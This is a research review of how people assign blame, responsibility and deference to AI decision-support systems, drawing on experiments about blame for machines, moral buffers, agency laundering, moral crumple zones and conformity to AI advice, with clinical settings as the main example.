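These impressions are common. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cite a survey of 300 Americans in which 67 percent attributed some level of consciousness to ChatGPT after interacting with it. "Some level" could be very little, and the same work treats the capacities to feel and to reason as separate dimensions, so a doctor might think a model highly intelligent but completely unfeeling.

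*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 115 people held more than 2,000 conversations with chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth and a grasp of the user's point of view made a chatbot seem more human. Competence did not, but it predicted how much people trusted the chatbot and how useful they found it. The effects were stronger for personal topics, such as relationships, than for factual ones. If the same is true on a hospital ward, removing "I" from the interface could make the software seem less like a colleague without much reducing the staff's reliance on it.

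### When agent talk is only shorthand

Saying that a machine wants or thinks something is often just an efficient way to predict what it will do. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) explains this with Dennett's three ways of making such predictions, using cars as the example. In the physical stance, we describe the chemistry of burning petrol. In the design stance, we say that pressing the pedal opens a valve and makes the car accelerate. In the intentional stance, we say that a self-driving car is signalling because it "wants" to change lanes. This last kind of description is less accurate than an engineer's, but it is quicker and usually gives the right prediction.

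Replacing such talk with a literal description shows whether it is still shorthand. A nurse who says "the alert thinks she's septic" could usually say "her readings crossed the threshold" instead and would do the same things next. The phrase becomes misleading when the nurse draws a conclusion that the literal description wouldn't support, such as that the alert must have allowed for the patient's recent surgery. This is especially risky when there is no alert. "The system isn't worried about him" suggests that something has assessed the patient and found no cause for concern, when the software may simply have received no new readings.

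This test is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody on the ward can restate its advice as a list of thresholds. The doctor can still ask narrower questions, such as whether the model had the latest scan.

The word "trust" raises a similar problem. *Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that speaking of trust in medical software makes it easier for clinicians, hospitals and companies to distance themselves from responsibility for harm. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) gives the reason that trusting a clinician places an obligation on the clinician, and a computer system cannot bear one. Saying "we rely on the score" would avoid implying that the system has obligations, though a ward that changed its wording might go on using the score in the same way.

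Stuart and Kneer tested whether people mean it literally when they say that a robot knows or wants something. They gave 513 Americans a story in which "Jarvis" spreads a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, depending on the version. Participants rated whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether Jarvis wanted it. They could then choose weaker, metaphorical descriptions, such as "knew" in quotation marks or "had information", but they did not switch to these for the robot.

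This counts against the idea that agent talk is always shorthand, but less than it seems to. In the versions where Jarvis knew, the story said "Jarvis knows this", so agreeing that Jarvis knew partly showed that people had read the story. The story did not say whether Jarvis wanted to pollute, and the average answer to that question was on the disagree side for the robot, the company and the employee. Attributing knowledge to the robot did not lead people to say it wanted to pollute.

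A companion experiment, reported in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, partly addresses this difficulty. Kneer and Stuart told 347 people that a robot was aware of a 20 percent risk of pollution, but varied the robot's abilities. A simple robot had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield. A more advanced one also had the concepts of pollution and human health, could use language and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most advanced also had something like emotions, but this made no difference to the results. Participants were much less willing to say that the simple robot knew it was putting people's health at risk, and they blamed it less, so they were not just repeating the story.

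Participants, however, judged all three robots' acts equally wrong. They called the simple robot's act wrong but mostly did not blame the robot, which is another reason not to infer one judgement from another.

### How blame for machines differs from blame for people

In the fertiliser story, people judged the act equally wrong whether a robot or an employee did it, but they blamed the robot somewhat less. They also blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when rain washed the danger away. Stuart and Kneer suspect that real victims remind people not to excuse the humans involved. Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, likewise found that people blamed artificial agents less across 18 kinds of misconduct, from insulting a customer to biased refereeing. But in some other experiments, particularly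 on self-driving cars, people blamed the machine more.

People also use different evidence. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, asked 625 people in Britain about nine mishaps involving "Alice", who was either a person or a machine. Participants rated how harmful, how intentional and how wrong each act was. On scales from 0 to 1, these equations fit their answers:

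human: wrongness = 0.161 + 0.204 × harm + 0.372 × intention + 0.226 × harm × intention

machine: wrongness = 0.199 + 0.334 × harm + 0.216 × intention + 0.158 × harm × intention

People forgive an accident more readily when a person causes it than when a machine does. For an act that does the greatest harm without any intention, the equations give 0.37 for a person and 0.53 for a machine, where a higher number means a harsher judgement. If the act is fully intentional, they give 0.96 and 0.91. Most medical errors are accidents, so patients might judge a wrong recommendation from software more harshly than the same mistake by a doctor. Zhang and colleagues also found that describing the machine as better able to plan and act moved judgements of it closer to judgements of a person, whereas describing it as able to feel did not.

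Who does the deciding matters as well. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States about a theft in which someone empties bank accounts by hacking. They varied who gave the instruction and who chose the method. Participants rated each party's causal role and blame separately, from 0 to 100:

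| Version of the story | AI: cause | AI: blame | Human: cause | Human: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 62 | 47 | 82 | 87 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 80 | 74 | 51 | 50 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 56 | 57 | 84 | 87 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 27 | 26 | 93 | 94 |

When the AI merely carried out an order, people thought it caused the theft more than it deserved blame for it. They gave the AI 47 points of blame, compared with 87 for a human who carried out the same order. Carro and Lagnado attribute the difference to autonomy, since a person is freer to refuse than a program is.

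The version in which the AI gives the order and the human acts is the closest to decision support. People gave most of the blame to the human, but they still gave the AI 57 points just for ordering the act. Unlike a bank robber, a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation is trying to help, so the figures probably understate how far people would excuse someone who followed bad advice in good faith.

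If a machine cannot answer for the blame placed on it, someone else has to bear that blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as jurors in non-medical cases, including a voice-cloning scam and the deletion of a company's files. They first taught the jurors to look for lack of care, causation and foreseeable harm, a stricter standard of fault than causation alone. Even so, 36 percent assigned some of the fault to the AI system in at least one case.

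Some jurors explained that the AI had some discretion of its own. Others gave it a share of the fault but added that it could do only what the company deploying it allowed. The jurors' fault ratings were barely correlated with how much they saw minds in the AI systems they used every day. The correlations were 0.12 for the ability to plan and 0.11 for the ability to feel, and neither differed reliably from zero. Kneer and Stuart had found a strong link between perceived knowledge and blame, but they asked about the robot in the story, whereas the jurors were rating other products. General beliefs about AI may not predict well what someone will say after a specific accident.

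The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors had first assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another divided it among the other three in proportion to their existing shares. The third ended with 25 percent for the victim, 30 for the company and 45 for the user. Blaming the software did not reliably protect the person who had used it. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had faulted the AI, the victim's or the user's share went up, and in 26 it rose more than it would have under a proportional division.

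### Objections to machines making moral decisions

If people readily saw computers as moral agents, they might be content to let them make moral decisions. They are not, as Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, showed in nine studies with North American participants. In most of them, people rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it was for a machine or a human to make a given decision:

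| Decision | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 2.80 | 4.33 |
| Parole | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| The same surgery, and the child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 |
| A drone strike that kills four children | 1.69 | 2.97 |

People objected even when the outcome was good, so their objection was more than a fear that the machine would get things wrong. They objected partly because they believed that machines cannot fully think or feel. Giving the medical computer an expressive voice and having it describe its emotions did not make its decisions significantly more acceptable.

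These results are about whether people think machines should be allowed to make moral decisions. Participants read that the machine was making the decision, and a person can accept that description and object for that reason. The studies are therefore evidence that people don't consider the machine fit to make moral decisions, but they don't show whether people think it decides, intends or deserves blame. Bigman and Gray say that they did not study blame, and they did not test whether people dislike machines making non-moral decisions just as much.

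Two of the studies are directly relevant to decision support. When people were asked who should decide about the child's surgery, 4 out of 100 chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer. The aversion to letting a computer decide offers little protection against the process Friedman and Kahn feared, because that process starts with a doctor taking advice from a computer, which most people find acceptable.

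Participants' aversion also weakened when they could see that the computer had a better record than the doctor. When both succeeded 75 percent of the time, 7 percent of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95 percent, 72 percent chose it. But when participants saw only one decision-maker, with its success rate and the average for doctors, a higher rate made no significant difference. A hospital that displays the two records side by side could therefore persuade people who would otherwise object.

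### What clinicians say

In most of these experiments, members of the public read about invented accidents. Clinicians have more at stake, and in interviews they seldom talk about the software as something to blame. A participant in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study in cancer care, said of a wrong interpretation that "it's always on the radiologist, not on the AI". A British doctor quoted in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* asked how much of the blame for wrong advice falls on the developers. Physicians in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* accepted that they remain responsible but objected that they do not control the systems' design.

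Patients tend to agree that a person must answer for the decision. One interviewee in *Indecision on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* placed responsibility with whoever "is holding the knife". Surveys summarised in *From Assistance to Autonomy* found that the public mostly holds physicians responsible when AI-assisted care does harm, while physicians more often blame developers and institutions.

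*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) asked 136 American prescribers who was responsible when a drug prescribed by an AI system harmed a patient. They could assign responsibility to the developer, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient, but not to the software, so the results do not show whether they would have blamed it. They assigned more responsibility to the organisations than to the individuals in all four versions of the scenario, though the gap narrowed when the system had reported low confidence and a clinician had reviewed and approved the prescription. Most respondents came from one university hospital system, and they had an obvious interest in how responsibility was assigned. "Who gets blamed?" one wrote, adding that they would never want to use AI if the clinician were held responsible at all.

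People can treat a system as an adviser without blaming it for errors. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) suggests that physicians may be inclined to treat AI recommendations like those of other medical consultants. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, 7 of 11 health professionals expected the cardiologist's role to stay the same, either because they saw the system as one source of information among many or because patients would still need to share in the decision. A consultant's opinion and a laboratory result are both sources of information, but a doctor who departs from a consultant's opinion usually feels obliged to explain why. The radiologist who says that every error is their own may feel the same obligation when they disagree with the software.

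## How a recommendation changes the user's own sense of responsibility

A radiologist who accepts blame for every error in principle may still feel that confirming a finding the software has already marked is different from making the finding alone. Cummings tries to explain this difference with the idea of a moral buffer: an interface can weaken people's sense of responsibility for an act even if they would never blame the computer.

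### The moral buffer

Cummings developed the idea mainly with weapons in mind. An operator can redirect a missile in flight towards a target more than 1,000 miles away and never see the people it kills. The military psychologist Dave Grossman, on whom Cummings draws, thinks that screens and thermal sights add emotional distance to physical distance. Cummings gives the example of a mission-planning program whose help feature is a cheerful cartoon dog. She suggests that the dog could make planners feel more detached from the deaths they were planning, but she had not measured how they felt.

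A doctor at the bedside is close to the patient, so in hospitals the argument depends more on how staff see the computer. If they see it as a legitimate authority, they may feel that they are only carrying out its decision. Cummings imagines staff telling themselves that the computer had decided to turn off the life support. People also feel less responsible for a task when they share it with a group, and Cummings thinks it likely that users pass some responsibility to the computer as they would to a colleague, though she presents this as a matter for research.

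The evidence on the effect of distance comes from war. Grossman reports almost no refusals to fire from far away and many refusals in hand-to-hand combat, although these situations also differ in danger, training and supervision. Cameras can make a distant target feel close. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review of research on drone crews, describes guilt among operators who select targets, carry out strikes and review the footage. Preliminary evidence suggests that these operators suffer more moral distress than those who only observe.

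Cummings also relies on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a "learner", who was an actor. Cummings writes that 70 percent refused when the learner was in sight, compared with 35 percent when the learner was out of contact. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) compiles the results of all the versions, and the 70 percent comes from one in which participants had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate. When the learner was only in the same room, 60 percent refused.

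| Version of the experiment | Participants who went to the maximum, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, not crying out | 26 |
| Learner in the next room, screaming | 25 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the plate | 12 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 |
| Another person gives the shocks, participant reads out the questions | 37 |
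| Participant chooses the strength of the shocks | 1 |

These results support the claim about distance, but they apply to decision support only by analogy. Milgram's experimenter gave orders, whereas a decision-support system leaves the choice to the user, and only one participant in 40 went to the maximum when free to choose the shock level. The version with recorded instructions is probably the closest to taking advice from a machine, but it produced less obedience than having an experimenter in the room, and participants still knew that a scientist had recorded the instructions. The version in which someone else gave the shocks fits Cummings's idea of shared responsibility better, though the other person was human.

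Milgram's counts of how many people obeyed don't show how responsible they felt, but later laboratory work has measured this. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, volunteers who followed orders to give someone real shocks felt less responsible and less guilty than when they could decide for themselves. As in Milgram's experiments, the orders came from a person.

### How a buffer differs from moral disengagement

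Cummings distinguishes the moral buffer from the psychologist Albert Bandura's concept of moral disengagement. Bandura (2002) explains in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* that people usually avoid acts that violate their own standards because they would condemn themselves afterwards. Moral disengagement is how they escape this self-condemnation. They may call dead civilians "collateral damage", blame the victims, say they were following orders, or point out that everybody in the group took part.

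Disengagement happens in a person's thinking, and a buffer is an artefact or procedure that makes it easier. A buffer can also exist before anyone has done anything wrong. A doctor who has followed good advice for years has nothing to excuse, but has already formed the habit of thinking "the system recommended it" and can use that as an excuse the first time the advice turns out badly.

Bandura notes that Milgram's experimenter openly accepted responsibility for what happened, which authorities outside the laboratory rarely do. Those authorities also need subordinates with a strong sense of duty, since people who disowned all responsibility would work only when told to. Bandura therefore separates duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions. A nurse could promptly and carefully carry out every step a sepsis alert calls for without feeling responsible for whether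 the patient needed any of them. A hospital that checked only whether staff responded to alerts would not notice that the nurse felt this way.

### Felt responsibility when the user can refuse

Two experiments with military personnel come closer to decision support, because the participants were free to reject the advice. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes cadets playing drone operators who decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. The cadets worked without support, with an AI that favoured attacking, or with a cautious AI. The advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when either AI advised them.

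An indirect measure of the cadets' sense of agency (their feeling of being the one who acts) rose in the morally difficult cases. People can evidently feel that they are acting and still report less responsibility, so a design that keeps users active doesn't necessarily keep them feeling responsible.

In *Split-Second Decisions*, cadets and officers again reported feeling less responsible when an AI advised them on whether to bomb a position, especially when they had little time. They seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the advice was obviously wrong. If so, AI advice may reduce that sense least when its errors are easy to see, which would be little help to a doctor who can't tell a wrong recommendation from a right one.

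Interviews in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) suggest that AI recommendations do not generally make people feel less responsible for their decisions. Participants faced moral questions after seeing what other people or an AI model had answered. Those who had read the AI's reasoning described it as a guide to the "correct" answer, but still considered the decision their own. "I felt that the authorship was mine", one said. Those who saw the AI's answers without its reasoning gave the AI little authority, and one felt "unquestionably superior to AI".

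The interviews also show why feeling responsible for a decision is a poor measure of independence from the system. Someone may adopt the system's reasons, forget where they came from and feel solely responsible for the decision. The moral buffer is then absent, but the system's influence may be just as strong.

### An experiment with one, two, four or six options

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how people's sense of responsibility changes when a system takes options away. In the study, 274 people, most without drone experience, oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as a failing battery or strong wind. Each situation began with a 40-second video showing the drone's camera view and sensor readings. Six actions then appeared, including flying higher, turning left and landing immediately, and participants had seven seconds to choose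 one or reject them all.

For some participants, the AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, so each person could choose from six, four, two or one throughout the experiment. In the first nine situations, the one action that would save the drone was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would have a crash to judge. They then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

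Participants with one action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about why it happened. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly, though a small difference could have gone undetected because Faas and colleagues chose the sample size to detect medium-sized effects. Even so, having any alternative at all seems to matter more than how many there are.

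The participants with one action were also the most accurate, because the only button they could press was the right one until the final crash. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, reports that these participants felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful, and that both gaps grew over the ten rounds. Among participants with a choice, those who felt more autonomous made more correct decisions. Feeling autonomous may have improved their decisions, or doing well may have made them feel more autonomous.

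Unlike ordinary decision support, this design prevents the user from taking a greyed-out action. A doctor who sees a recommendation can still order something else. Participants with one action could reject it, but the drone would then get no help, and they rejected it only 22 times in about 700 decisions. They were in a similar position to the Patriot operators, who could veto the computer's solution but had little opportunity to find a better one. The participants' perfect record may also have affected the ratings, because after nine successes with the only available button, it was natural to blame the tenth result on something else.

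Nobody could have prevented the crash in the final round, so the participants who felt more responsible for it had misjudged their situation. They had seen several plausible actions and presumably thought that another one would have worked. Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible when they have a meaningful choice, but in that round the choice only had to look meaningful. They warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, and their experiment suggests that this could work. An interface can therefore make people feel responsible without giving them any control, which matters for any design meant to preserve users' ability to overrule the system.

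### Whether the participants saw the AI as a moral agent

If users feel less responsible, the responsibility may have moved to the machine or disappeared. *Don't blame me* is inconsistent on this point. Its abstract says that ratings of the AI's and the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. The results section supports this for the developer, but reports a significant overall effect for the AI, with a difference between the one-action and six-action groups. It says the AI's ratings "varied more" in the one-action group, but the test compares how highly the ratings rank, not how widely they spread, so the text leaves unclear which group rated the AI as more responsible.

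The effect on the AI's responsibility was small. Dividing each test statistic by the number of participants minus one gives a rough measure of effect size from 0 to 1, which is 0.36 for participants' own responsibility and 0.04 for the AI's. Having no choice therefore lowered participants' ratings of their own responsibility by much more than it could have raised their ratings of the AI's. This is possible because they rated each party separately, and the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

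Faas and colleagues found that participants held the AI and its developer equally responsible, and that those without a choice felt less responsible themselves. They infer from this that participants treated the AI as a moral agent. They worry that overseers who do the same might assume that an AI had taken moral considerations into account when it had not.

The questionnaire can't show that participants held the AI morally responsible. The statement about the AI was "The system was responsible for the crash of the drone", without the word "morally". A driver can agree that worn brakes were responsible for an accident without thinking that the brakes did anything wrong. An equal rating for the developer doesn't show moral responsibility either, since a participant could mean that the system caused the crash and that the developer should have prevented it. The questionnaire asked about blame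 and punishment only for the participant.

Other studies give reasons to prefer the causal reading. The computer science students who blamed the computer in Friedman and Millett's interviews nearly always justified this by pointing to its part in the chain of events. In an experiment on car warning systems described in Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?*, people gave an AI assistant some of the responsibility but still saw it strongly as a tool. Adding the word "moral" might not solve the problem either. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025), people gave robots described in mental terms more moral responsibility for bad outcomes than for good ones, but did not rate the bad outcomes as more intentional.

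The participants may still have seen the AI as a moral agent. To find out, researchers would have to ask them whether the AI deserved blame, whether it should have acted differently, and whether they would give the same answers about a faulty propeller.

### Shedding, laundering and misplacing responsibility

Feeling little responsibility is a fault only in someone who was responsible. Suppose again that a sepsis alert fails to go off and a patient dies. A nurse who saw that the patient was feverish and confused, but did nothing because there was no alert, has shed their own responsibility. If managers had raised the alert's threshold to reduce false alarms, and now explain the death by saying that the algorithm found no sepsis, they are blaming the software for a result of their own decision. If the nurse had no symptoms to notice and no way to check the readings, a hospital that disciplines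 the nurse is punishing them for something they could not control.

Some people seem to use a machine deliberately to shed responsibility. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants shared money with a recipient and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave away significantly less. Generous people were more likely to involve the AI than selfish ones, perhaps because they would otherwise have felt worse about keeping the money. But participants chose whether to involve the AI, so some who did may already have decided to keep more.

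*Diffused responsibility*, an analysis of clinical decision support, describes a case that is harder to judge. A clinician disagrees with a recommendation but follows it because the system has always been right before, and the patient is harmed. Trusting that record may have been reasonable, so the clinician has not obviously shed responsibility. The clinician would still be responsible for not asking whether this patient was an exception.

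Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, call hiding behind a system "agency laundering", by analogy with mixing illegal cash into a legal business. An agent launders its agency if all of the following are true:

1. The agent is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. It gives a process, person or other entity a causal role in that area.
3. It credits that entity with morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
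4. It thereby obscures how far its own actions caused the results.
5. As a consequence, it fails to account properly for events for which it is responsible.

One example without any technology is a head of department who wants to abolish a subject and appoints a committee of people who already agree. When colleagues complain, the head says the committee decided. The colleagues can't ask for the head's real reasons because the head appears to have none.

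Rubel and colleagues think that Houston's school district did the same with EVAAS, a system that scores teachers by their pupils' test results. The district used the scores when dismissing teachers and defended them as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. But a pupil's progress depends on much besides the teacher, so teachers who lost their jobs for being "ineffective" received a faulty explanation. They could hardly check it, because recalculating one score meant recalculating them all.

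By contrast, Rubel and colleagues find no laundering in the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after referring to his score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The state's supreme court accepted this use of the score because the judge had given independent reasons for the sentence, and it barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Giving independent reasons keeps the judge answerable, but Rubel and colleagues concede that the judge might have reached the program's conclusion first and found the reasons afterwards. A judge could do so sincerely, like the participants who followed an AI's reasoning and felt that the decision was theirs.

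### The moral crumple zone

Human operators can also receive too much blame when a system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for an operator who is blamed for a failure over which they had limited control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

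One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the automation handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The wings then met the oncoming air at such an extreme angle that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot corrected the angle, the warning restarted. American news reports focused on the pilots' loss of control, although Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the part on other aircraft.

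The pilots made a serious mistake, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover, but she objects that the blame did not reflect how far designers, managers and regulators had shaped the situation. Operators were blamed in the same way after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. They shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, which they needed to know.

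Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the Therac-25 accidents, the machine gave technicians no sign that it had overdosed anyone, and the public heard of the accidents only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects operators to become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had little control over, mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents in which they could apparently have stepped in. An expert with a formal right to override a recommendation always appears to have had that chance. Elish's cases show how operators can end up with the blame, but she chose them to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often this happens.

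Reminding staff that they are responsible may help a nurse who ignores visible symptoms, but it makes matters worse for one who had no way to check the alert. In the drone experiment, participants with a single button would have become a moral crumple zone if their employer had blamed them for the last crash. Their low sense of responsibility accurately reflected their position. Whether such an operator would be legally liable is a separate question.

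### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a learning system does, whereas shedding, laundering and misplaced blame all assume that somebody is. A learning system can change its own rules while in use, so neither its makers nor its users can predict what it will do, and nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible for the result. Matthias called this the responsibility gap. Rubel and colleagues discuss his examples, which include a program that diagnoses lung cancer and wrongly alarms many healthy people.

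Rubel and colleagues do not decide whether responsibility gaps exist, but they argue that claiming one can itself be a form of laundering. In another of Matthias's examples, a toy robot that learns its way around a home injures a child. The manufacturer may not have been able to predict that particular movement, but it could have tested whether a heavy, unpredictable toy might knock a small child over, and it chose to sell the toy.

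*When Doctors and AI Interact* holds that only humans can be moral agents, so it would also reject filling the responsibility gap by blaming the machine. Responsibility could then fall only on the people who built, bought and used the system. They can answer for putting an unpredictable program on a ward, for how they tested it and for what they told the staff. If they did all of this well and a patient was still harmed, there may be no one to blame, as sometimes happens when a carefully tested drug has a rare side effect. To claim this about its lung-cancer program, a hospital would first have to show how it had measured the false alarms.

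## How deference develops and when it is justified

A doctor can feel fully responsible for a decision even if they formed no opinion before reading the system's recommendation. Deference means giving the system's judgement more weight than their own, or even replacing their own judgement with it. This is sensible if the system is more likely than the doctor to be right about that particular patient, but deference can grow through ordinary use whether or not it is.

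### From first use to routine acceptance

People learn how far to trust most machines by using them. Lack and colleagues, in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, give the example of a washing machine that consistently underestimates cycle times. Its owner can compare the forecast with the clock a few times and learn to allow more time. A doctor new to a sepsis alert can similarly examine every patient who triggers it and note how often it was right.

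After a run of correct alerts, a doctor who keeps checking the system's alerts rarely finds a mistake. Suppose a thorough check takes five minutes and catches every error. If the system is wrong once in 20 cases, the doctor spends 100 minutes checking for each error found. If it is wrong once in 100 cases, the doctor spends more than eight hours. A busy doctor therefore has good reason to check less as the system gets better.

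Doctors who check the system less also notice fewer of its errors, so its record seems to improve. Some predictions can even cause the outcome that seems to confirm them. If doctors stop treating a patient because the predicted risk of death is very high, the patient will probably die, and the prediction will look correct.

A language model's advice takes more work to check than a washing machine's forecast, because one sentence may be accurate and the next wrong. Lack and colleagues cite research finding that fewer than 1 percent of users clicked through from Google's AI-written search summaries to the source. Many of those searches presumably didn't matter much, but programmers also often accept AI-written code after only a light review, despite the known risk that it is insecure.

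Eventually the user may stop treating the advice as one piece of evidence among several. Lack and colleagues describe a study in which some participants saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts and responded that "the model must know something I don't". At this stage, a contradiction that would have made a doctor doubt the system when it was new makes them doubt their own knowledge instead.

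### What a run of correct advice can prove

Like the Riyadh program's 109 correct predictions of death, 100 correct recommendations in a row are less reassuring than they seem. Such a run is compatible with an error rate of about 3 percent, because a system that is wrong that often still has about a 5 percent chance of making no errors in 100 cases. Shorter runs are much weaker evidence. A system that is right 95 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of being right 20 times in a row, so many doctors who try it for a week or two will see no errors.

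In a run of 100 patients, most cases are common. Suppose 5 of the patients have an unusual condition for which the system is right only 70 percent of the time. The system still has a 17 percent chance of being right about all five, in which case the doctor has no reason to suspect a weakness.

Lack and colleagues call the resulting mistake a fallacy of composition, in which people assume that a system that does one part of a job well can do the whole job. A program that detects pneumonia well on chest scans may do badly with rarer diseases or with scans from a different population, and a doctor who has watched it succeed with pneumonia has learned very little about how it will perform in those cases.

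### Zagzebski's pre-emption thesis

Replacing one's own judgement with someone else's can be rational. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski explains this with the idea of an epistemic authority, a source that a person reasonably believes is more likely than they are to get a question right. According to her pre-emption thesis, as Lack and colleagues summarise it, the authority's view gives the person a reason that replaces their own weighing of the evidence, rather than just adding to that evidence. Patients often treat doctors this way when they accept a diagnosis without weighing the symptoms themselves.

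Replacing one's own judgement with an expert's could work better than adding the expert's advice to it. If a pharmacist is right about drug interactions 95 percent of the time and a customer is right 60 percent of the time, a customer who always accepts the pharmacist's advice will also be right 95 percent of the time. A customer who makes an exception whenever they feel sure the pharmacist is wrong will probably do worse, because the pharmacist has usually already considered whatever made the customer feel sure.

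One objection is that people who set aside all their own reasons cannot notice when the advice is absurd, such as advice to give ten times the maximum dose of a drug. The thesis is easier to defend if it covers only the question the authority is answering. A doctor could stop weighing the signs of sepsis personally but still ask whether the readings are current, whether the system works well for this kind of patient, and whether the output makes sense. Doctors are also in a better position than the customer, because they know more than the system about some of their patients.

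Lack and colleagues think that a technology's authority is legitimate only if the user understands what it does and what it cannot do. For example, researchers can reasonably have a language model summarise articles they have chosen if they know that it does not check whether the articles are true or find missing ones. They do not have to understand how the model works. Lack and colleagues borrow a comparison with medicine, where doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing how they work because good trials have shown which patients the drugs help.

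### Human-like presentation and perceived superiority

Zagzebski's theory concerns when deference is rational. Lack and colleagues also try to explain why people defer to language models when doing so isn't rational. Many models display a series of steps before or alongside an answer, such as "first, I identify the relevant variables", which look to a user like a person thinking a problem through. These steps can make the answer more accurate, but they do not always reflect how the model reached it.

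Lack and colleagues argue that this human-like presentation makes deference possible, because people hand over a judgement only to something that seems capable of judging. But they do not think it is enough, since most people would not ask a randomly chosen adult to calculate a drug dose, even though every adult can think. People defer when they also believe that the model is better than they are at the task. This belief combines an old assumption that machines are precise and objective with a newer impression that language models understand things as people do.

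Lack and colleagues present no new data to test this conceptual argument. The conversations that Kadambi and colleagues studied offer some support, since a chatbot's competence predicted how much people trusted it but did not make it seem more human.

### An experiment on conformity in moral dilemmas

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* reports an experiment with 165 participants in Russia, adapted from Solomon Asch's studies of people who go along with a group's wrong answers. Participants judged 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In 12 of them, the researchers had participants hear an answer that most people would find unacceptable. In interviews, people who had followed an AI's reasoning still felt that the decision was theirs.

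One group heard the answers from six actors posing as fellow participants on a video call. Two other groups heard them from what they believed was an AI, but was really an assistant playing recordings in a robotic voice. In one of these groups, the supposed AI added a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. A control group answered without hearing anyone else.

The researchers measured conformity by how far people's answers were from a set of reference answers, so a lower score means more conformity. The average score was 1.12 with the human group, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. The difference between the two AIs was statistically significant, but the difference between the human group and the AI that gave reasons was not. With only about 40 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

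Participants answered aloud and on a private form. In the human group, 56 percent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 percent for the AI that gave reasons. The researchers conclude that the AI's reasons had changed what people thought, whereas the group had often changed only what they were willing to say. But people may see less need to hide their opinions from a machine. Participants were not asked for their views on the dilemmas beforehand, so the written answers do not show whether any individual changed their mind.

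The scoring is also hard to interpret. According to the paper, the reference answers came from the control group, and the advice was meant to contradict them. If so, being close to the reference answers should indicate independence, not conformity. The interviews fit the researchers' reading of the scores, so the mistake may be in the description of the scoring, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

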